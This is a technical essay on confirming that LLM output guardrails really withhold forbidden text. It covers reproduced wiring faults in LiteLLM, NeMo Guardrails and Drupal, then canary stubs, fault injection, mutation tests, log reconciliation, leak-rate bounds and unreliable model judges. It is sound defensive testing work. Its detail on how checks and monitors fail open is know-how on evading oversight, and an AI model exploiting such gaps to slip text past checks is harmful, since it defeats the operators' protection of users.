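### What the 18 cases can support

The 18 cases come from 11 groups of projects, so the problem isn't confined to one library or one team's habits. LiteLLM accounts for four cases, Promptfoo (a tool for testing language-model applications) for three, NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for two each, and seven other projects for one each. Six cases are in languages other than Python.

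| How Liao classifies the 18 cases | Number |
|---|---|
| The older version already had a boundary for this kind of message, and it failed | 9 |
| An existing policy did not extend to a newly supported kind of message | 8 |
| The boundary behaved differently before and after the repair, but the case fits neither description | 1 |

All nine failures of established boundaries affected decisions to enforce a rule. Four were adapter failures, three were authority failures and two were carrier failures. The surface failures all involved the new kinds of message, where it is more debatable whether the software was broken or merely incomplete. That distinction does not matter to an operator who has promised that no unreviewed text reaches users.

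Fourteen of the 18 cases affected an enforcement decision. In five, the software let through content that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote. In three, a tool call or hand-over continued when it should have stopped. In the other six, a configured hook, limit or rule update failed to take effect. The 14 cases are not equally strong evidence of harm. Liao observed the software's own action in seven and the behaviour of a configured boundary in six. In the last, Liao had to supply an artificial component to receive the result. Of the four cases that did not affect an enforcement decision, three affected material given to an evaluator or a safety prompt, and one affected only what an observer could see.

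Only some of these cases concern text on its way to a user. Among those Liao describes individually, the NeMo pattern matcher clearly does, and the redaction of LangChain streams appears to. The Invariant and Haystack cases, a Promptfoo limit on tool calls, and a LiteLLM fault in reading tool calls from a stream concern an agent's actions. Another LiteLLM case and the second NeMo case concern text or images sent to the model. LiteLLM's faulty rule updates could affect any kind of check. For example, if the pharmacy added "five milligrams" to its rule but the running software kept the old version, the check would work correctly but apply the outdated rule.

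The tool-use cases are still relevant because an output check depends on the same fields, streams and adapters. They are evidence of how connections break, but they don't show that users saw forbidden text.

Liao's cases also do not establish a failure rate, because Liao started from public repairs and chose cases that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time. One search found 195 promising reports and code changes, which yielded nine new cases. A random batch of 55 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project had accepted) contained no confirmed cases, and neither did a separate set of eight high-risk candidates.

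Finding none in 55 pull requests is weak evidence that such repairs are rare. If one pull request in 19 repaired such a fault, a random batch of 55 would still contain none of these repairs about 5 per cent of the time. Liao also searched 300 recently closed pull requests, 186 of them merged, using rules fixed in advance. A search for relevant terms picked out 27 candidates. Liao excluded 23 and confirmed one, and three were still under examination. These figures count repairs, so they omit faults that nobody has noticed. An operator can conclude that such faults occur in widely used software, but can't estimate the chance that a particular product has one.

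### What a configured check is evidence of

The AI module for Drupal, a system for managing websites, lets administrators attach a pattern matcher to a model's input, its output or both. In March 2026, ajv009 (2026) quoted the code that handled output in *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*. The code returned a pass for every reply without reading it, along with the message "Output processing is not applicable for this guardrail." A ready-made configuration attached four such checks, for email addresses, phone numbers, credit cards and bank account numbers, to both input and output and was described as protecting both, but the checks worked only on input.

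The report was written with AI assistance and reviewed by its author, but the quoted function is short enough that a programmer can confirm the fault by reading it. The programmer had used "pass" to mean "not applicable", so a fail-closed gate would have received a completed pass every time and wouldn't have helped. A separate value for "not applicable" would have let a strict gate withhold the text, though refusing the attachment would have been better still. The proposed repair doesn't settle how to handle streamed replies, since one of its options is to skip the scan and log a message.

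An administrator who looked at the settings would have seen four active checks on output. Other kinds of evidence are stronger, but each can miss a fault:

| Evidence | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|
| The configuration lists the check | Drupal's check returned a pass without reading the text |
| The log shows that the check ran | The check read an empty or outdated field |
| The log shows that the check reported a violation | NeMo's library had no mapping from a match to a block |
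| The log shows that the gate received a fail | The text had already gone out |
| A canary on this surface did not reach the reader | Another surface, or a later version, has the fault |

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes an automated test that blocks a release unless the records show that a monitor scored every risky step. In one constructed example, the monitor had scored one of three risky steps, so the test failed, reported 33.3 per cent coverage and listed the two unscored steps. This would expose a check that never ran. But the paper acknowledges that even with 100 per cent coverage, the records don't show what the monitor saw or whether its scores were right.

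A check may also log a failure too late to block the text, as when a system streams output to the user before checking it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) similarly notes that a late verdict on an AI agent's action can support a later reaction but can't prevent the action.

### Why complete coverage is hard to confirm

Like the test on the drawing, canaries cover only the routes somebody has listed, so a single unlisted route makes a claim of complete coverage false.

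Software updates can also give model text new paths through the library. The release of NeMo Guardrails that introduced the pattern matcher also added a component that runs checks around every model call an agent makes, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version. NVIDIA records that version 0.22.0 then added streaming to a second engine for running checks. A setting that seems unrelated to blocking can matter too. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* reports a fix to a check in which a language model reviews the reply. Before the fix, if a developer had turned on `enable_rails_exceptions`, the software didn't carry out the check's instruction to stop.

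Gateways that translate between suppliers' formats, such as LiteLLM, can also silently lose parts of a conversation. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examines these losses and finds separate translation code for streamed and complete replies, so a canary sent through one path doesn't test the other. If the pharmacy changes its model supplier, the check may receive text in a different form even though nobody there has edited the check.

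Liao's cases support only part of the claim about updates. Eight of the 18 involve newly supported messages and show policies lagging behind the software. But none of the 18 shows a connection that worked, then broke, and was then repaired. Liao compared only the faulty version with the repaired one, so some of the faults may have existed from the start.

An application that ignores the result of a check still appears to work, so customers have no reason to complain. The first report of the problem may come from someone harmed by a reply that the check should have stopped.

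Complete coverage is still possible in a small application with one model, one page and no stored text. Its operator can draw every route on one diagram and test each one, though the results hold only until the next update. A gate that requires an explicit pass makes lost verdicts visible. Failures then go unnoticed only when the check passes something other than the text the reader gets.

### Whether a single exit removes the difficulty

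A list of routes is largely unnecessary for the ROUTES condition if all text leaves through one gate and network rules and keys close every other way out. The gate still has to be connected to a check, and Liao's four families show what can go wrong with that connection.

| Family | What can still go wrong at a single exit | What the exit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The exit holds the whole message, but the check reads only one field | Assemble the exact text for display first, and check that |
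| Adapter | A missing mapping releases every failed reply on every route | Release text only on an explicit pass |
| Authority | The exit forwards two versions of the text, and the check has read only one | Send only the version that the check read |
| Surface | The exit relays a new format that the check can't read | Refuse any format that nobody has approved |

The objection therefore holds only for an exit with all four additions. These additions are easier to build and review in one place than in a dozen, which is a strong reason to have a single exit. However, an exit that refuses unfamiliar formats will break new features until somebody extends the check, which is why API7's gateway forwards unfamiliar data on some routes.

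A missing mapping at a single exit exposes every route in the application, whereas a missing mapping in one of 12 separate gates exposes only one route. However, a single exit also allows one canary that should fail to reveal the fault for every route, as long as the text takes the same form on each.

None of the four additions would have caught the fault in Drupal. Its check would have returned an explicit pass without examining the text, even if it had received the exact text for display in an approved format. The developers could have found the fault by reading the function, or by sending a reply containing an email address and looking at what appeared on the screen.

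## Testing the system from model to reader

The most direct test of an output check is to send a forbidden text through the whole system and see what comes out. This is hard to do with a real model, which may refuse to write the text or word it differently each time. A tester can replace the model with a stub, a small program that accepts the same requests and always returns the same prepared text. This setup can test ROUTES, CONNECTION, WITHHOLDING and IDENTITY. Testing ADEQUACY instead requires measuring how accurately the check judges realistic replies.

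### A stub that always writes the canary

The pharmacy's team sets up a copy of the live system and replaces every model in it, including the ones that write titles and overnight summaries. Only one field, such as the title, holds a canary in each run, as in a canary contract. Each field has its own canary, so if one appears on a screen, the team knows which field it came from.

The canary has to fail the check. The forbidden string "ZEBRA-7316" works for a pattern matcher, but a classifier would likely pass it, so the team attaches it to a sentence the classifier reliably rejects, such as "Take 5 mg of warfarin daily. ZEBRA-7316". The string makes the text easy to search for.

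The test then uses every route on the list. It submits a question, presses "try again", drops the connection and resumes, opens the side menu, exports the conversation and requests a reply from another program. Afterwards it searches for the canary in everything a reader could receive: the visible page, the raw data sent to the browser, emails, notifications, downloaded files, error messages and a transcript of any speech. The search must find the canary even when formatting codes split it or a file format encodes it. It must also wait for the slowest route, the overnight summaries, which arrive the next morning.

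The team also needs a harmless text, with a marker of its own, that the check should pass. This text must reach the reader and match the copy the check read, character for character. Without this test, a gate that withholds everything would get a perfect score. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) includes a fault of this kind, planted in a gateway that screens AI agents' tool calls for hidden instructions. The gateway released nothing, whatever the verdict, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy couldn't detect the fault because the classifier hadn't changed.

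### The positive control

If a test of the notification route finds no canary, the gate may have stopped it, or the test account may have had notifications switched off. To find out which, the team switches the gate off in the test copy and repeats the run as a positive control. If the canary still doesn't arrive, the team can't tell from the first result whether the gate works.

Each route and each delivery mode needs its own positive control, because a search that works on complete replies may miss a canary that arrives in two chunks. If a test can't run, the team should count it as a failure. Xu and Tao (2026) similarly say in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* that when a check has to skip a property it can't observe, the system should plausibly fail closed if a violation would be irreversible.

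### Deliberate faults

The team has to break the check on purpose to test WITHHOLDING. For the first three faults below, the stub writes the canary, and a test program replaces the check when the fault requires a particular answer from it.

| Fault | How the team causes it | What the reader should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Slow check | Return a pass after the gate's time limit | The fallback reply, and nothing more when the late pass arrives |
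| Crashed check | Stop the check while it is reading the text | The fallback reply |
| Malformed verdict | Return a pass with extra characters after it | The fallback reply |
| Lost connection | Cut the customer's connection partway through, then reconnect | Only text that has passed |
| Restart | Restart the application while the check is running | The fallback reply or nothing, but never a saved draft |
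| Policy update | Forbid the canary after the check has passed it and before the gate releases it | The fallback reply, if the operator promises that every reply meets the current rule |

The faults should be repeatable, or the team can't tell whether a repair worked. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of how applications switch between model suppliers, uses a fixed list that sets the turn at which the supplier fails in each of 150 conversations. Every system under test therefore gets the same failures at the same points. The failures are timeouts, server errors and rate-limit refusals. A pharmacy could use a similar list for its check. The test should also record that each fault took place, because if a check that was meant to be slow answers in time, the test hasn't shown how the system handles a late answer.

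Few published tests from 2025 and 2026 break the check itself. Zhang and colleagues did so when they removed the step that feeds their classifier, and *Deletion Is Not Substitution* tested four faults, though in a gateway for tool calls. Most related tests break other parts of the system. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects timeouts, malformed output and five other faults into the tools an agent uses. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) makes tools return empty or incomplete results with a status code that signals success. Both methods would transfer easily to an output check, but their results are little help in estimating how often a gate fails open, so an operator has to run its own tests.

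### How many combinations to test

With 12 routes, six faults and two delivery modes (complete and streamed), the pharmacy has 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 combinations, or cells, to test. One cell might be a crashed check during a streamed, regenerated reply. Each of the 24 pairs of route and mode also needs two runs without a fault, one with the gate on and one with it off, adding 48 runs.

If five of the routes, such as emails and exports, never stream, the team can drop 5 × 6 = 30 impossible cells. The lost connection still needs testing for complete replies, even though there is no stream to interrupt, because a customer who reloads the page during the check could see a saved draft.

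| What the team tests | Cells | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 144 | Faults that aren't among the six |
| Every combination except streaming on routes that don't stream | 114 | A route that has started to stream since the team made its list |
| Each fault once on each route, alternating modes where the route allows both | 72 | A failure that needs one particular route, fault and mode together |
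| All six faults on the main reply only | 12 | Any other route with its own gate or its own error handling |

If an automated cell takes a minute, 114 cells take less than two hours, and there is no good reason to test fewer. The 72-cell version makes sense when people have to do some of the work by hand. Testing faults on the main reply alone is defensible only if the team has shown that every route uses the same gate. The positive control can help show this, because the canary should arrive on all 12 routes when the team switches off that one gate.

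A cell may also need several runs, because a policy update can arrive before the check starts, during it, or between the verdict and the release. For streamed text, the team should also split the canary at every character, as Frost did with his violations.

### Sabotage tests

If every test passes, the system may be sound, or the tests may be unable to detect a fault. Software engineers use mutation testing to distinguish the two. The team deliberately removes one connection in a copy of the application, such as the line that sends titles to the gate, and runs all the tests. At least one should fail. If none does, the tests would also miss the same break if it happened by accident. The team then restores the connection and repeats the process with another.

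*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) gives a small example from software that controls AI agents. All 43 tests passed on the intact program. Disabling five protections one at a time made 2, 15, 4, 3 and 2 tests fail, so the tests detected every removal. The developers acknowledge that five removals can't show that the tests are adequate, but a test that fails when a protection is removed is better evidence than a large number of passing tests.

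Ordinary tests are bad at detecting missing restrictions. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 small changes to ten systems in which several AI agents share the work, and ran the agents 29,601 times. One system was an airline's help desk, where the agent that answers general questions may not change a seat booking. Without that ban, the system can still answer most customers' questions, so a test that asks ordinary questions rarely detects the change.

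The study compared three simple stand-ins for common practice with a full set of tests that included an attempt at every forbidden action. For 177 of the changes, an agent could be led to make a tool call that the original system forbade.

| Tests | Share of those 177 changes detected |
|---|---|
| A developer's quick tests | 56% |
| A random tenth of the full set | 40% |
| Tests of whether the agents complete their tasks | 50% |
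| The full set | 100% |

The full set's score is perfect by design, because a change counted only if some test in that set could detect it. The partial sets' lower scores are still informative. The hardest change to detect was the deletion of a restriction, which the three partial sets detected in only 19 to 28 per cent of detectable cases. Disconnecting a gate is similar to deleting a restriction, because neither change stops anything from working.

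Tests can miss a broken protection when a backup does the same job. Xu and Tao studied the part of a chat program that assembles the visible conversation from messages arriving over several channels. Their 11 checks passed a correct version and failed a thoroughly broken one, which is the usual evidence that such checks work. Then they removed only the code that recognises a message it has already received. All 11 checks still passed, because a second mechanism, meant to keep messages in order, also discarded the duplicates. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it ran a pattern matcher and a classifier on every reply. If the matcher were disconnected, the classifier would still stop "Take 5 mg". The team therefore needs a separate canary for each check, one that the other check would let through.

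Someone other than the test writer should choose some of the deliberate faults used to evaluate the tests. After adding a twelfth check, Xu and Tao froze the set and asked a reader who hadn't seen the test inputs to specify ten single faults. The checks caught five. Two of the others corrupted the program's internal records in ways that no check could detect. The remaining three had no effect during testing because no test input made the faulty code behave differently. In one, the program ignored capitalization when it compared conversation identifiers, but every identifier in the tests differed by more than capitalization. In a live chat program, that fault could put one customer's messages in another's window. Five new inputs, judged by the existing criteria, exposed all five missed faults. This shows that the diagnosis was right, but the enlarged set still needs to be tested against faults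 that weren't used to build it.

The switch that a team uses for sabotage can be faulty too. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) audited their own software for running small language models as agents. Its documented `anti_loop` switch was meant to turn off the protections that stop a model from repeating itself, but it turned off only one and left at least six others running. The existing test confirmed that the one protection was off, and nobody had tested whether the others were. Anyone who relied on the switch in an experiment would have mistaken the effect of removing one protection for the effect of removing them all.

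In the pharmacy's system, a switch called "output check off" might leave a second check running on some routes. The canary then wouldn't arrive in the positive control, which would at least alert the team. In a sabotage run, though, the team might wrongly blame its tests. The team can prevent this by listing every component that can stop text and confirming the state of each before the run.

The audit covered 49 settings and switches and found four defects that 625 tests had missed. The program's loader silently dropped one section of the settings, and the tests missed this because they supplied their settings directly instead of using the loader. Another defect confused bytes with characters. The tests missed it because they used plain English text, in which each character takes one byte. For Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, the program allowed about three times the intended amount. An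 output test should therefore start the application with its production settings and include some canaries in non-Latin scripts. The audit was one author's review of one program, so it doesn't establish a general defect rate.

### Reconciliation in operation

Tests cover only a copy of the system on the day they run. To monitor the live system, the operator can compare the messages readers received with the gate's release records. Each entry in both collections lists the conversation, the route and a fingerprint of the text. If the four conditions hold and every released message arrives, the two collections match exactly, including the number of times each entry occurs.

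| Difference | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| An entry in D has no match in R | A reader received text that no gate released |
| An entry in R has no match in D | Released text never arrived, or the record is false |
| Both, for the same conversation | Something changed the text after its release |
| Both, with the same text in different conversations | The text went to the wrong customer |

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) uses a two-way match of this kind for the actions of AI agents. Metere's tests compare his own product with a competitor's, so the scores deserve caution, but the method is sound whatever the product. His entries record each action's type and target but not its content. An output check also needs the fingerprint, because otherwise a reply that changed after its check would still match. Metere also covers actions that fail halfway,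 which affect the world but show up as unauthorised because their record is marked as failed. Interrupted streams would cause the same false alarm unless the gate keeps a record for each chunk.

The operator has to match individual entries, not just compare totals. If the gate released a million messages and readers received a million, the totals would agree even if 300 released messages never arrived and 300 unreleased ones did. Fallback replies and other text written by staff have known fingerprints, so the operator can set them aside before matching.

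The list of deliveries must come from a source that doesn't depend on the gate. If the gate's own log supplied both lists, a title that bypassed the gate would appear in neither, and the lists would match. The pharmacy could use the public web server's log and the mail company's record of sent messages. *guardscope* applies the same principle to AI agents by comparing a control's own records with an independent record of what the agents did.

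Reconciliation detects a leak only after someone may have read it. The operator should therefore run it every few minutes and set off an alarm for any delivery without a release, so that staff can close the route quickly. Reconciliation also can't detect leaks through a channel that neither log records, such as a mail service that one department set up for itself.

### What a clean result supports

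Suppose the gate leaks at random in a share p of trials. The chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a leak put the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At a million replies a day, a 0.1 per cent rate would mean 1,000 leaks a day. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

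For this calculation to hold, the trials must be roughly independent and represent the conditions of actual use, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains for tests of harmful model behaviour. Sending the same canary 3,000 times on a quiet afternoon meets neither condition. If the gate leaks only when a reply is longer than 2,000 characters, 3,000 short canaries will not reveal the leak. The trials should vary in length, language, load and timing.

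Provoking a failure takes far fewer trials than waiting for one. Suppose the check times out once in 1,000 replies and the gate then fails open. Seeing a leak with 95 per cent probability would take about 3,000 ordinary trials, but a single forced timeout exposes the fault. Kaur makes the point more generally, using invented rates. Suppose a test produces a failure 90 per cent of the time if the system is unsafe and 10 per cent if it is acceptable. One clean run of that test is as strong evidence that the system is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test whose corresponding failure rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent.

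None of this applies to a route that the team didn't test. If route i leaks at rate pᵢ and gets nᵢ trials, the chance that every trial is clean is the product of one factor for each route:

*(1 − p₁)ⁿ¹ × (1 − p₂)ⁿ² × … × (1 − p₁₃)ⁿ¹³*

Suppose the pharmacy tests 12 routes and forgets the thirteenth. Then n₁₃ is zero, and the last factor is 1 whether that route never leaks or always leaks. The clean result is equally likely in both cases, so it isn't evidence about whether the thirteenth route leaks.

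Even for the tested routes, the evidence is weaker than the total number of trials suggests. If 3,000 trials are split evenly among the 12 routes, each route gets 250, and the bound for any one route is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. A bound that holds for all 12 at once has to be looser. The standard correction for M known categories, which Colombi, Beraha and colleagues discuss in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), is ln(M/0.05)/n. With 12 routes and 250 trials each, it gives 2.2 per cent.

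Colombi and colleagues prove that when the list of categories has no known end, no useful bound fixed in advance is valid in every case. They offer bounds calculated from the data instead, but their model assumes that each category has some chance of appearing in each sample, and a route missing from the test plan has no chance. Sampling the independent delivery log gives that route a chance, though a small one if the route is rare. If a route carries one message in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 messages will miss it 74 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to reconcile every message and not just a sample.

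### When to test again

A result applies to the versions and settings that the team tested. The team should store these with the result, so anyone can see when the live system no longer matches them.

| Change | What it can break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New endpoint or feature | ROUTES: it may send text around the gate | The drawing of routes, then all tests on the new route |
| New model or supplier | CONNECTION: text may arrive in a field the check doesn't read | Canaries in every field, in both delivery modes |
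| New framework or gateway version | CONNECTION and WITHHOLDING: hooks and defaults may change | Everything, including the faults |
| New client, such as a phone app | ROUTES and IDENTITY: it may request, store or display text differently | All routes that end in that client |
| New check, rule or setting | CONNECTION and WITHHOLDING: the gate may misread the verdict | The canary, harmless text and faults on every route |

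Liao offers canary contracts as a template for regression tests for framework updates. The team can run all the tests automatically before each release and block the release if any test fails or doesn't run.

The system can change without a release, for example when a supplier alters its service or a colleague turns on a feature in an administration page. The team therefore also needs to test the live system on a schedule by sending a few harmless canaries through test accounts.

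The stub also goes out of date. If the real model starts to return its reasoning in a new field, an older stub will leave that field out, and every test will pass while customers read unchecked reasoning. The team should regularly compare the stub's output with recorded replies from the real model and add any missing fields to the stub.

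## Text that passes every rule and is still unsafe

A system can meet the first four conditions and still show someone dangerous text if the rule doesn't cover the harm or the check misjudges the text. ADEQUACY is the hardest of the five conditions to meet because it depends on what the text means to the reader.

### A dose ten times too high

Suppose the pharmacy adds a second assistant that is allowed to tell parents the dose of children's paracetamol. A mother asks how much to give her daughter, who weighs 12 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram the child can have 180 mg, which is 7.5 ml of a suspension with 120 mg in every 5 ml. The model leaves out the decimal point and writes: "Give 75 ml. Source: our children's paracetamol leaflet. This is general information. Ask a pharmacist if you are unsure." That dose is 1,800 mg, which could damage the child's liver.

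| Check | What it measures | Verdict on "75 ml" | Verdict on "7.5 ml" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the reply names an approved leaflet | Pass | Pass |
| Disclaimer | Whether the reply advises asking a pharmacist | Pass | Pass |
| Banned phrases | Whether the reply contains a phrase on the list | Pass | Pass |
| Dose calculator | Milligrams per kilogram, against a limit of 15 | Fail | Pass |

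The source, disclaimer and phrase checks are compliance checks, which test whether text meets a written rule or has a required form. All three worked correctly. But they return the same verdicts on the dangerous reply and the correct one, so their passes are no evidence about the dose. The pharmacy also needs a hard-safety rule, which holds whatever a reply's other merits: no reply may state a dose above the child's limit. The calculator enforces it with one line of arithmetic:

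*75 ml × (120 mg ÷ 5 ml) ÷ 12 kg = 150 mg per kilogram*

The calculator needs two facts that aren't in the reply: the child's weight, which is in the mother's question, and the strength of the suspension, which is in the product record. A check can therefore read the whole reply and still lack the information to judge it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) measured how much such information can matter in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents and gives the same documents to its output check. In 200 examples, the check made the right decision 96.0 per cent of the time with the documents and 69.5 per cent without them. Most of the difference came from good answers that the check blocked because it could no longer verify them.

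The calculator can also be wrong. If the mother types 26 because she weighs her daughter in pounds, and the application reads the number as kilograms, the model will recommend 390 mg. The calculator will pass it, because 390 mg is exactly 15 mg per kilogram for a 26 kg child. The girl will get more than twice her limit, and the check will miss the error because it uses the same wrong weight as the model.

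### Test results that leave the rule untested

A team can easily mistake evidence that its software works for evidence that its rule is adequate. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. The assistant must cite a source for every substantive answer, and it must refuse to recommend courses, speculate or handle personal data. It passed all 12 integration tests, which check whether components work together. The listed test categories are conversation, routing between departments, public access and citation quality, none of which is about refusing.

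In a separate test, the assistant refused 12 of the 14 queries it should have refused. One of the two failures was a request for speculation. In the other, a query about the university's Aiken campus retrieved material from the Columbia campus, and the check didn't detect the mismatch. As with the child's dose, the source was genuine but the information was wrong for that reader. Because the sample is very small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from 57 to 98 per cent.

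The citation requirement may still have helped. Two reviewers found unsupported claims in two of 20 answers when the system didn't require a citation and in none of 20 when it did, although a difference that small could be chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested their whole system on SAFESHIELD-Bench, a set of 600 scenarios they assembled. It handled 102 of 105 hallucination scenarios correctly, but only 84 of 120 output-safety scenarios, or 70 per cent. They explain that output safety often calls for a normative judgement. The failures included pseudoscientific claims and comparisons between protected groups. Such sentences can be polite and free of banned words, so a check has to judge what they imply.

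An overall score can also hide how good the output check is. On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, Zhou and colleagues report the same attack success rate with and without the output check, 0.25 per cent, or one request. The output check had little left to catch because the input check had already stopped nearly everything. With the input check switched off, the output check reduced successful attacks from 66 to 27. An operator who wants to know whether an output check is adequate has to test it on text that has got past the other defences.

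### A tutor that gives away the answer

The most detailed evidence on a gate's benefits and drawbacks comes from *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*. Whether a sentence from the paper's AI tutor gives away too much depends on how much help the student should get at that point. For example, the tutor may have to ask for the next step, or give a hint without the decisive calculation. It can release a worked answer only if a trusted record, such as one from the instructor, allows it.

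A program checks each reply for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and decisive operations. If a reply fails, the gate sends a fixed fallback suited to the kind of help that is due. An optional second check uses a language model that reads the conversation and the reference solution.

The experiment used 599 prompts, each with one reply proposed by Gemini 3.5, a Google model. The prompts and proposed replies stayed the same, so only the treatment of the finished text varied. Three Gemini models then judged whether each delivered reply revealed too much, without knowing which treatment it had received. They also scored helpfulness from 1 to 2.

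| Treatment | Replies replaced | Flagged by a majority of judges | Flagged by any judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.918 |
| Check logs violations, gate ignores them | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.918 |
| Gate enforces the check | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.390 |
| Gate enforces both checks | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.383 |
| Stricter setting | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.298 |

Logging changed nothing, since the students would have received the same text. Enforcement made a large difference, but helpfulness fell by more than half the scale. The gate replaced 84 per cent of the replies, although a majority of judges had objected to only 30 per cent. The majority had therefore accepted at least 322 of the replaced replies, and at least 111 had no flag from any judge.

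The published totals don't separate the remaining flags on original replies from those on fallback replies, but they do give a minimum for the fallbacks. When the gate enforced the first check, it let 96 original replies through, so at least 158 of the 254 replies flagged by any judge were fallbacks. Under the stricter setting it let only 18 originals through, so at least 219 of the 237 were fallbacks. The 11 replies flagged by a majority of judges can't be divided this way, because all or none of them could be among the 96 originals.

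Most of the remaining objections were therefore to fixed text written in advance. Some of these fallbacks may have revealed too much, or the judges may have been wrong about them. In a second experiment, with 480 simulated attempts to extract answers, the full system reduced majority flags from 42 to 8. Seven of those eight conversations had drawn a majority flag before the gate intervened, but the eighth drew one only after a fallback replaced the original text, so a fallback can turn an acceptable outcome into a flagged one. An operator should review fallback replies against the same rules as model text, and also make sure they are safe for someone in an emergency.

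The tutor's check shows the risk of tuning a rule to its test. The program at first caught 40 per cent of leaks in 200 cases written for the test. After a revision it caught all of them, with no false alarms, but as with Frost's proof, this perfect result didn't show that the rules were right. The program then caught none of the leaks in 200 new cases that tested encoded answers. The language model did better on the new cases but still missed 17 of 100 leaks.

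### How far to trust a model as judge

Majority flags on the tutor's replies rose from 11 to 14 with the second check, but the rise is partly noise in the judging. The check changed only two replies, which can account for at most two of the three extra flags, so at least one verdict must have changed on a reply that stayed the same.

The judges also disagreed widely. In the 480 unprotected conversations of the second experiment, one Gemini model flagged 275, another 41 and the third 16. All three flagged fewer conversations after the gate was applied, so the finding that the gate reduces flags is more reliable than any estimate of how much.

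Three people then rated 240 conversations, half with the original text and half with the text the gate released. Measured against the majority rating, the panel of models cleared 98.9 per cent of the acceptable conversations but caught only 10.4 per cent of the leaks, about five out of 48. The raters found leaks in 32 of 117 original conversations and 16 of 119 released ones, so by their count the system halved the number of leaks. By the panel's count, leaks fell by four-fifths over the whole experiment.

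The human ratings are also an imperfect standard because the raters often disagreed, and the comparison wasn't part of the original plan. But a panel that misses nine leaks in ten can't support a claim that leaks have stopped, so the zero in the table's last row means only that no majority of these models objected. Before an operator relies on a model to judge its replies, people should label a sample that includes known violations, and the operator should measure how many of them the model catches.

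### When a perfect check is possible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for some rules, better engineering can't remove all these errors. They assume that the model can write any finite string of characters, that the rule is a fixed set B of forbidden strings, and that a check is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes the text. They call a check exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

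*An exact check exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it belongs to B.*

An algorithm that decides whether a string is forbidden can serve as the exact check. Conversely, an exact check gives a way to decide whether any string is forbidden. The check may also take the user's prompt into account, so the first step is to search for a prompt that leads the model to write the string. This search always succeeds because the model can write any string. Running the check on that prompt and string then gives the answer.

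If no algorithm can decide the rule, every check is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a check were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections. A check that blocks every forbidden string must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Rules about what a program does can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly judge every program against them. Suppose a rule forbids any program that would delete a customer's files. For any program that deletes nothing, we can write a new one that runs it to the end and then deletes the files. The new program breaks the rule exactly when the original eventually stops. An exact check could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

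The theorem has less practical force than its title suggests, and Amer and colleagues are careful about its limits. Real services cap the length of a reply, so the number of possible replies is finite and an exact check exists in principle, if only as an enormous list, though nobody may know how to write it. The theorem also doesn't account for how often a model writes each string, so it sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use.

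Narrow rules can still be enforced exactly. A program can recognise every text that contains a banned phrase. A monitor that sees each action of a running program, and can stop it, can block every action on a list, even though no check could always predict from the program's text whether those actions would occur. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. Software can enforce a daily spending cap exactly, but a ban on emailing personal information needs a judge that can make mistakes. Software can also enforce the pharmacy's dose limit exactly, provided that weight, strength and volume are in known fields and the numbers are right.

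Most failures of ADEQUACY have more ordinary causes. The pharmacy's phrase list missed the 75 ml because nobody had written a rule about quantities, and the tutor's check missed encoded answers because its rules didn't describe them. A rule such as "nothing harmful to this reader" runs into difficulty before any computation starts, because nobody has defined which texts it forbids. The theorem is most useful for rebutting a supplier's claim that its check can enforce any rule perfectly.

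### The harm of blocking too much

An operator with an imperfect check may decide to block anything doubtful. Amer and colleagues object that withholding text can also be unsafe, because the text may contain a warning, a remedy or evidence that the rule itself is wrong. For example, if the pharmacy blocked every reply that mentions both warfarin and bleeding, it would block bad advice about bleeding but also the instruction to call an ambulance.

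They connect this to the theorem by supposing that an operator promises both that no forbidden text gets out and that nobody is harmed for lack of a permitted one. If somebody might need any given permitted text, the check must pass every permitted text and block every forbidden one, so it has to be exact. No such check exists for an undecidable rule and a model that can write anything. They accept that a weaker promise may be possible, because several texts can often meet the same need and the operator has to deliver only one. A fallback reply with the emergency number meets the bleeding patient's need, but not that of someone who needed to know which painkiller is safe with warfarin.

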